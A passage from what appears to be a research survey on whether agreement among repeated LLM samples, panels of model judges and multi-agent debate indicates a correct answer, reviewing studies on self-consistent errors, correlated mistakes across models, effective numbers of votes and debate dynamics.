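Position can't explain agreement on AIME, which has no options. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, looked for a more general explanation in Ding's data:

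1. They set aside one set of 50 answers to a question.
2. From the other sets for that question, they estimated how often the model gave each answer.
3. They simulated independent answers with those frequencies.
4. They compared how strongly the simulated answers and the real ones agreed when the majority was wrong.

The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The researchers also sampled five newer open-weight models with one fixed prompt, and for these the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both tests. The gap on AIME may therefore come from the students' different prompts, which could have led GPT-4.1 to favour different wrong answers.

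These results suggest that repeated samples are roughly independent of each other but favour the same answer, which on some questions is wrong. The researchers conclude that an answer is still more likely to be correct when more samples agree on it, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

### Errors in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's temperature-zero answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models, at least on the two sets of science and trivia questions in the study.

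Semantic entropy failed on these self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 on the model's other errors. Across four models and both sets of questions, the AUROC on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

Such scores are almost inevitable because these errors are defined as answers that all mean the same, which gives them zero entropy. A right answer can tie with a self-consistent error but can't have lower entropy, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so the score shouldn't exceed 0.5. If 92% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.46. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the researchers calculated entropy from different samples. More importantly, these errors don't disappear as models grow.

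Tan and colleagues detected self-consistent errors better with probes, which are small programs trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity. When they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of question, its AUROC on these errors was between 0.75 and 0.86. Adding a second model's internal activity as it read the answer raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helped because repeated errors often differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, training a probe requires questions with known answers, and probes did worse on kinds of question they weren't trained on.

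### Does reasoning make errors more alike?

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect by sampling. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't show whether reasoning is the cause. Althoubi avoided this problem by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which left each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged.

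Althoubi measured how alike the errors were with a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong responses to the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer. If n responses are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose three of eight responses to a problem are right and the other five give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The five wrong responses form ten pairs, three of which match, so the index is 0.3. The formula gives the same value, (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. The index would be 0 if all five wrong answers differed and 1 if all five were 12.

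The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning had no effect, ten rises in ten independent comparisons would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. These comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same five tests, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. But when Althoubi looked only at problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode, the index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data, so the pattern isn't just due to reasoning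 leaving a harder set of problems.

Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, but the index can also rise because reasoning removes the scattered errors and leaves the common one. Suppose that, in the example above, reasoning corrects the responses of 15 and 20. Five responses are now right and three are still 12, so the index rises from 0.3 to 1 even though the common error is no more frequent. The right answer also wins the vote, which was previously tied. Comparing the same problems in both modes doesn't rule this out, because it can happen within a single problem.

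### Why voting still works with reasoning

If errors are more alike, voting should correct fewer of them. Yet in the results given earlier for MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors of both reasoning and ordinary models. Althoubi measured this as a fraction of the headroom, which is the share of questions a model still gets wrong and so the most that any method could add. If accuracy rises from a₁ with one response to a₈ with a vote of eight, the fraction of headroom gained is

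(a₈ − a₁)/(1 − a₁).

A model that improves from 96% to 97% gains a quarter of its headroom, and so does one that improves from 86% to 89.5%.

Voting held up partly because reasoning also left fewer problems on which it matters whether the wrong answers match. The right answer wins whenever most responses give it, so errors can decide the vote only when fewer than half of the responses are right. Althoubi calls this the danger zone. On average, 37% of problems were in the danger zone with reasoning off and 14% with reasoning on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

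Voting may work slightly worse for reasoning models inside the danger zone. Across all eight set-ups, voting gave the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. This difference could be due to chance.

With reasoning on, the models gave more right answers, but agreement also became somewhat less useful for finding the wrong ones that remained. On the four tests other than MATH-500, its average AUROC fell from 0.87 without reasoning to 0.81 with it for the 8B model, and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

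### Questions on which voting backfires

Bay and Yearick found that a vote over many responses returns the model's most common answer, so it does worse than a single response when the right answer is the second most common.

Bahuguna found that a vote among 64 responses was less likely to be right than a single response on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 points for Llama.

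Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains on the remaining questions can outweigh the losses. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the right answer 55% of the time. A single response is then right on 34% of questions on average. A vote over a very large number of responses gets the first six questions wrong and the last four right, for an accuracy of 40%.

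Someone who can't tell the two groups apart should therefore still vote. Bahuguna also counts every loss equally, so a drop from 3% to zero counts as much as the largest drop, 47 points.

The count would be more useful if the asker could tell which questions not to put to a vote. Bahuguna accepted the majority of eight responses if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise held a vote of 64. For Qwen, this scored 36.8%, almost the same as the 36.9% from always using 64, and reduced the average number of responses from 64 to about 40. Ding similarly found that stopping once the answers agreed saved 60% of the samples without lowering accuracy. Agreement can thus show that more samples won't change the answer, even when it is little evidence of whether the answer is right.

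Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time when at least three quarters of the responses agreed, and about 30% of the time otherwise. High agreement didn't help for Llama, whose majority answer was then right 28.6% of the time. But Llama's single responses were right only 27.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there were few well-founded answers that could be identified by agreement.

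The probability a model gives to its chosen letter didn't help either. In a separate set of Qwen's responses, the letter chosen in those that disagreed with the majority was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most probable letter. Bahuguna infers that the model had settled on an answer in its reasoning before it wrote the letter.

Bahuguna does not establish why agreement was such a poor guide to correctness. Althoubi suggests that reasoning is the cause because it concentrates errors on the same answer, but Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode. A simpler explanation is that GPQA includes tempting wrong options, so many of a model's wrong responses to a question give the same answer.

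### How much agreement is enough?

If a model's wrong answers are spread out enough, high agreement guarantees that its most common answer is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves this using a number L that measures the spread. If the right answer has probability c, the wrong answers together have probability 1 − c. The errors are spread at level L if no single wrong answer has probability greater than (1 − c)/L.

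If the most common answer is wrong, its probability is at most (1 − c)/L, which can't exceed 1/L. So an answer with a probability above 1/L must be right.

Two earlier examples show how the threshold works. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time has an L of 7. The threshold is 1/7, or about 14%, and the right answer is above it. If the right answer still has 30% but one wrong answer has 40% and three others have 10% each, L is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The threshold rises to about 57%, and no answer reaches it. When all the errors fall on one answer, L is 1 and the threshold is 100%, so even a unanimous answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

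The rule applies to a model's true probabilities, which a small sample only estimates. The larger difficulty is that calculating L requires knowing which answers are wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring L on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold to other questions. In their own tests, among questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which gives thresholds of 67% to 75%. But half of those questions had an L below the median and would need a higher threshold, so these thresholds offer no guarantee. Any threshold below 100% fails if the model always gives the same wrong answer to even one question.

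### Changing the question

Asking a model the same question again keeps any wording or layout that may have misled it. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether changing the presentation helps. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked three models that read images the same question about each chart. Agreement across the eight styles had an AUROC 0.10 higher on average than agreement among eight answers about one unchanged chart. Voting across the styles was also 5 to 6 points more accurate.

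Most of the detectable effect came from drawing the chart with different software. Changes to colours and fonts had no clear effect. The charts were all synthetic and the models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the benefit may differ for real charts or newer models.

Khanbayov and Kurban also trained one model on its own majority answers, and rewarding agreement made it repeat more of its mistakes. On two kinds of chart left out of the training, its answers became more consistent, but the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 points over five runs.

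In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) altered written questions instead. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four finance tests and changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. They wrote three versions for each kind of change and scored how closely the answers agreed with each other and with the original answer. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

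Consistency still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Because 90% of all answers scored that high, about 90% of the errors would have too if consistency were unrelated to correctness. Highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time, and the rest were wrong 34% of the time. Keeping only the highly consistent answers reduced the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

The researchers also report that a stricter threshold would hardly help, but this follows largely from their scoring. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, a single disagreement lowers the score to 0.59. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore selects the same answers.

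Paraphrasing was no better at exposing errors than varying the instructions for how to reason. It left 5% to 6% of answers both consistent and wrong, compared with 5% for the varied instructions. Translation left about 4%, but this figure doesn't count the right answers that translation also made inconsistent. On contest mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* also reports no benefit from giving each sample a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first.

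Changing how a question is presented seems most likely to help when it removes the cause of the mistake. Redrawing a chart can correct a misreading, and shuffling the answer options can expose a tendency to avoid option D. But a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

### Asking about related facts

A model that really knows a fact should also know related ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned this idea into a score. They collected about eight related questions for each fact and sampled the model's answers. If the model answers the main question correctly with frequency p and the m related questions with frequencies p₁ to pₘ, the score is

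p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

If the model always gets the main question right and answers two related ones correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. With self-consistency alone, the score would be 1.

Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other supposed agents agreed on Palis.

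They then compared high- and low-scoring facts under similar pressure, again using only questions the model had always answered correctly. When simulated peers gave or hinted at a wrong answer, the accuracy of four models fell by 11 to 19 points on the highest-scoring third of facts and by 23 to 29 points on the lowest-scoring third.

This shows that the score helps predict which right answers a model will abandon under pressure. It doesn't show that the score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer in the comparison started out right. The score also requires known answers to the main question and all the related ones, so someone without an answer key can't calculate it.

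Cohen and colleagues' cross-examination method also relies on related questions and needs no answer key, but they tested it on GPT-3.5 and other models of that time. A current model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another might pass the same examination.

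## How many independent opinions a panel of models provides

Several studies have measured how far the errors of different models overlap on questions with known answers.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They left out right answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

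Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the HuggingFace questions have ten options, so random choice would give a match only 12.7% of the time, but the average was 42.3%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than they would by chance.

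Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people who get a question wrong often pick the same one. But matching errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which pairs of models match most often. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also matched more often. On HuggingFace, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy match an estimated 5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On HELM, the estimated difference is 13.5 points.

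These factors explain only part of the variation, and models from different developers may not give independent opinions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a panel that included both would have counted almost the same vote twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers in place of the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

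### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂ and each question has n options, it is

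a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement exceeds chance by 0.147 out of a possible 0.347, so κ is about 0.42. κ would be 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical models that are always certain.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar to each other on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

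Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which gives little support to the explanation that better models miss only the hardest questions, where all models tend to give the same wrong answer. Another possible explanation, which neither study rules out, is faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Accurate models would both give the right answer more often, and questions with wrong keys would make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

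Both studies also used HuggingFace's leaderboard, so they overlap. Kim and colleagues' HELM results are better confirmation because they come from a different set of models, and the effect of accuracy was larger there.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

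### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli used the correlation between judges' errors to calculate a panel's effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the panel. The panel had nine model judges from seven developers. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli scored their answers against the majority label of 100 annotators.

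With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k. When the votes are correlated, averaging divides it only by k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). For Kohli's nine judges φ was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

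The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. The difference was two items, fewer than the 11 ties that Kohli broke arbitrarily. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had behaved the same individually but made independent errors.

All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51 they chose the same wrong label, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time (290 of 319). When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The judges were about four times as likely to be unanimous when the majority was right (290 of 720 items) as when it was wrong (29 of 280).

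Kohli repeated the test on three other collections. SNLI uses the same three labels. In AlphaNLI, models choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

| Collection | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

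Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference to the effective number of independent opinions on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Many of these items have no clear answer. Kohli chose a third of them from those on which annotators disagreed most, and a judge that sides with a large minority of people is not clearly wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. The models also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly, which accounted for about half of the errors on the items that all nine missed, though "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of items overall.

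Human panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same formula. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, rather than following individual annotators across items. This removes the effect of any habits that one person carries from item to item, so the comparison may make human panels look more independent than they are.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't make them independent. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, and other pairs averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers had only 1.93 effective votes. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that mixing model families lowered error correlation but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

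### Why adding more models stops helping

If new judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ. For Kohli's panel, this limit is about 2.6, and five judges already provide 1.96 on average.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar limit for accuracy. In their model, each voter forms an impression of the case from a shared part and a private part, and votes according to whether the impression passes a threshold. The correlation between impressions, ρ, is called the latent correlation. The private parts cancel out as the panel grows, but the shared part remains. If each voter is right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

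Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is about 14%. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, so even infinitely many voters remove less than a third of the errors.

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for errors in mathematical solutions and programs, and judged whether answers to questions were true. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them helped very little. For open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. Latent correlations are higher than error correlations. For voters who are right half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.41, close to Kohli's figure.

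A different voting rule can still make a correlated panel more useful. If accepting a bad program does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel can require more than a simple majority to accept a program. Li and Hai chose the voting threshold using half of their cases and tested it on the rest. Accounting for the difference in harm reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and accounting for correlation as well brought the total reduction to about 16%.

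### Questions that every model gets wrong

When every model answers a question wrongly, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore sets a ceiling on accuracy of one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The ceiling applies to votes and to routers, which are programs that decide which model should answer each question, but not to methods that can produce a new answer.

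Correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models in a panel get the same question wrong. The table illustrates Chen's proof with two panels, each with models A, B and C, answering four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Models wrong in panel 1 | Models wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

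In both panels, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. Two independent models that are each wrong half the time would also be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is zero in panel 1 and 25% in panel 2.

The all-wrong rate doesn't determine the result of a vote either. Panel 1 has a ceiling of 100%, but its majority is right on only one question, while Panel 2's majority reaches its ceiling of 75%. The effective number of votes, which depends only on pairwise correlations, is three for both panels.

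Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several tests, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. The counts are small, so the ranges are wide.

| Test | Models | Questions all models missed | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard (harder contest problems) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
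| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (at most about 3%) |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The MATH-500 rate is probably too high. Chen's best model scored only 83.6%, whereas Liu reports 95.2% for a vote over 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a vote over 15 answers, missed only about two of the 500 questions, so an older model should be able to answer at least 15 of the 17 questions that all of Chen's models missed. Chen left out dedicated reasoning versions of the models, which may explain part of the difference. The marking program may also have rejected right answers, since correcting an earlier fault in the marking had changed one model's accuracy by 26 points.

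This also affects one of Chen's main conclusions. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1% on MATH-500, less than half the observed rate. Chen attributes the excess to a shared cause of failure that pairwise correlations miss. A faulty key or marking rule would have the same effect, because it would mark every model wrong at once. The programming result is less open to this objection, since Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the tests, but it rests on five problems.

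### What multiple choice hides

The GPQA results depend on the answer format. Chen removed the options from the questions and had five models mark each written answer against the reference answer. There were 10 questions out of 79 that no model answered correctly, compared with none in the multiple-choice version. However, fewer models answered the free-response version, which by itself makes joint failure more likely. The count also depended on the marking rule. It was 3 if one favourable verdict was enough and 19 if all the markers had to agree.

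Luck explains much of the difference. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. With many models, a multiple-choice test will therefore have almost no questions that every model gets wrong unless the models favour the same wrong option, so a low rate of such questions doesn't mean that any model knew the answers.

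Free response can still be better for someone who relies on agreement, because models that all fail may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement reveals the failure. Switching to free response can therefore raise the all-wrong rate while lowering the shared-error floor.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5% of the questions, and a majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

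The researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answers, but that a vote can't identify them because the models' errors are correlated. The 98.4% figure doesn't support the claim that the models know the answers, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The models clearly weren't all guessing, since all 15 were right on the same 95 questions, but the figure can't show how many of their other right answers reflected knowledge.

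There is better evidence that models share errors. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This average overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, because the figure for those is always 100%. It is still high for questions with three wrong options.

The vote was less accurate than Gemini partly because the members shared errors and partly because each had one vote, though their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If three voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, even with fully independent errors, because the two weaker voters outvote the strong one too often. On the law questions, the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost ten points above their average.

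Every model answered the same five questions incorrectly, and most of those questions are poor tests of legal knowledge. One required a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. The correct answers to two others were "both" and "none", options that the models tended to avoid. Manrique and colleagues describe the fourth as ambiguous and the fifth as a matter of contested doctrine. Among the other very hard questions, one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended, and another had an option reading "thirty percent (10%)". More votes wouldn't help with the missing resolution or the recent ruling, but a source would.

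### When a panel beats its best member

A panel at Amazon did better in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check 12,726 artificially generated product listings. For example, if a listing for a laptop stand mentions its silver finish but not its weight, the judges should accept "silver" as the colour, reject "black" and answer "unknown" for the weight. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes. Yet it scored 95.2%, against 92.1% for the best single judge.

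Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three judges using three models averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for three judges using one model with three prompts. Errors were also less correlated between models (0.34) than between prompts for the same model (0.53).

The panel's lead over its best judge is less certain than it looks. For 89% of the listings, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the generator's label as correct because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel was automatically scored as correct on all of them. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%. Correcting for such errors would lower the panel's score by about two points, while the best judge's score could rise or fall. However, none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the check was wrong, so unanimity was a good sign that a verdict was correct on this task.

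Comparing each panel with both its average and its best member explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| MNLI, 9 judges | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Product listings, 21 judges | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

All three votes beat the average member by between 4 and 10 points. The vote lost clearly to the best member only on Colombian law, where that member was 16 points better than the average. On the other two tests, the best member's lead over the average was about four points. The effective number of votes is less helpful than this lead for explaining how a panel compares with its best member. It was 2.2 for the MNLI panel, which roughly matched its best judge, and 2.35 for the SNLI panel, which lost to its best judge by 6.5 points.

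Chen's results also suggest that the models' relative skill matters. Across all 455 three-model panels drawn from 15 models, the majority answer was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared answers from different models with repeated samples from the best one. With three answers each, the mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

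The larger gains Liu reports were mostly over repeated answers from one model, which is an easier baseline to beat than the panel's best member. The largest gain was on open-answer contest mathematics, whereas Kim, Kohli and Manrique and colleagues all used questions with a few fixed options. Adding other models of similar skill may therefore improve on sampling one model many times, but a panel may do worse than the best available model if weaker members outvote it.

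Identifying the best model requires an answer key, as Kohli notes, and the best model on one test may not be the best on another. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI. In Chen's, Claude Opus 4.8 led on the easier mix, but the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on MMLU-Pro. Scoring the best model on the same questions used to pick it also slightly overstates its accuracy, because some of its lead may be luck.

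Choosing the right model for each question is harder still. Chen trained several routers to do this, and the most accurate scored 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall record. Without an answer key, the asker doesn't know which model has that record. On the Colombian questions, picking one of the 15 models at random had an expected accuracy of 74.6%, so the vote would have been the better choice.

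## Whether discussion makes agreement more reliable

A vote alone gives models no chance to correct each other's mistakes. If they read each other's answers first, a model that has misread a number can correct its answer. But a wrong argument can spread in the same way, so researchers disagree about whether models should exchange arguments before voting.

### How multi-agent debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow:

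1. Several copies of a model, called agents, answer the question separately.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. The majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counted 595 gems and another counted 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent changed its answer to 560, then to 595 in the next round.

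The agents in this procedure have no assigned side and try to agree, unlike in the kind of debate where two models argue for opposite answers before a judge.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, with the ChatGPT of 2023.

| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | Not reported | 73.8% |
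| MMLU | 63.9% | Not reported | 71.1% |

Debate clearly beat the vote on arithmetic, but its four-point lead on GSM8K could be due to chance. Debate also used more computation, since each agent answered more than once. Some debates reached the right answer after every agent started with a wrong one, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

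### Why agreement after discussion is weaker evidence

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. If they answer separately, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. One model is wrong on another 38.4% of questions, and two are wrong on the remaining 9.6%.

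Suppose the models discuss each question until they agree, and they always settle on the majority's answer. The final answer is right 89.6% of the time, the same as with a vote. But every answer is now unanimous, so a unanimous answer is right only 89.6% of the time.

One confident model can do more harm by persuading the others to abandon a correct answer. For example, when three models are asked whether Einstein failed mathematics, two might answer "no", then change their answers after the third says "yes" and describes a failing school report in convincing detail. An immediate vote would have given the correct answer, two to one, but the asker instead sees all three models agree on a falsehood. If this happens on a quarter of the questions that only one model gets wrong, the group's accuracy falls to 80%, no better than a single model's.

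A lone model with the right answer can also change the others' answers. In this example, though, a lone dissenter is wrong four times as often as it is right. Discussion therefore improves on the vote only if a dissenter is more than four times as likely to change the others' answers when it is right as when it is wrong.

Agreement after discussion can still be evidence. Like the editor in Coady's example, a model that changes its answer adds some support for the new answer if it accepts good arguments more readily than bad ones. The asker can also record the models' first answers and count those.

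*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate in groups of three agents with a vote on their first answers. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate for Qwen and Gemma models, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Debate also made the agents more likely to be wrong together, so their agreement was equivalent to fewer independent votes.

Much of the agreement may not come from persuasion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), unanimity among model judges rose sharply after one round of debate. Showing the judges each other's verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of that increase, and showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%. Asking each judge to look again, with no mention of the others, produced 79.6%. After the debate, the researchers replaced one judge's vote at a time with the result of a check that ran the program. This changed the majority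 in none of the 2,037 cases, because too few close votes were left.

### Two theories of debate

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) treats each response as a sign of an underlying idea, such as a way of reading the question. A model infers the most likely idea from the question and the other responses, then answers accordingly. If a response is twice as likely under one idea as under another, five such responses multiply the odds in favor of the first idea by 2⁵, or 32. That would be correct if the responses were independent, but the models may all have learned the same mistake.

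Three results follow:

- With identical models, the chance that another round changes the leading idea approaches zero as the number of models grows.
- If enough responses share an idea, they drown out the other responses and even the question itself.
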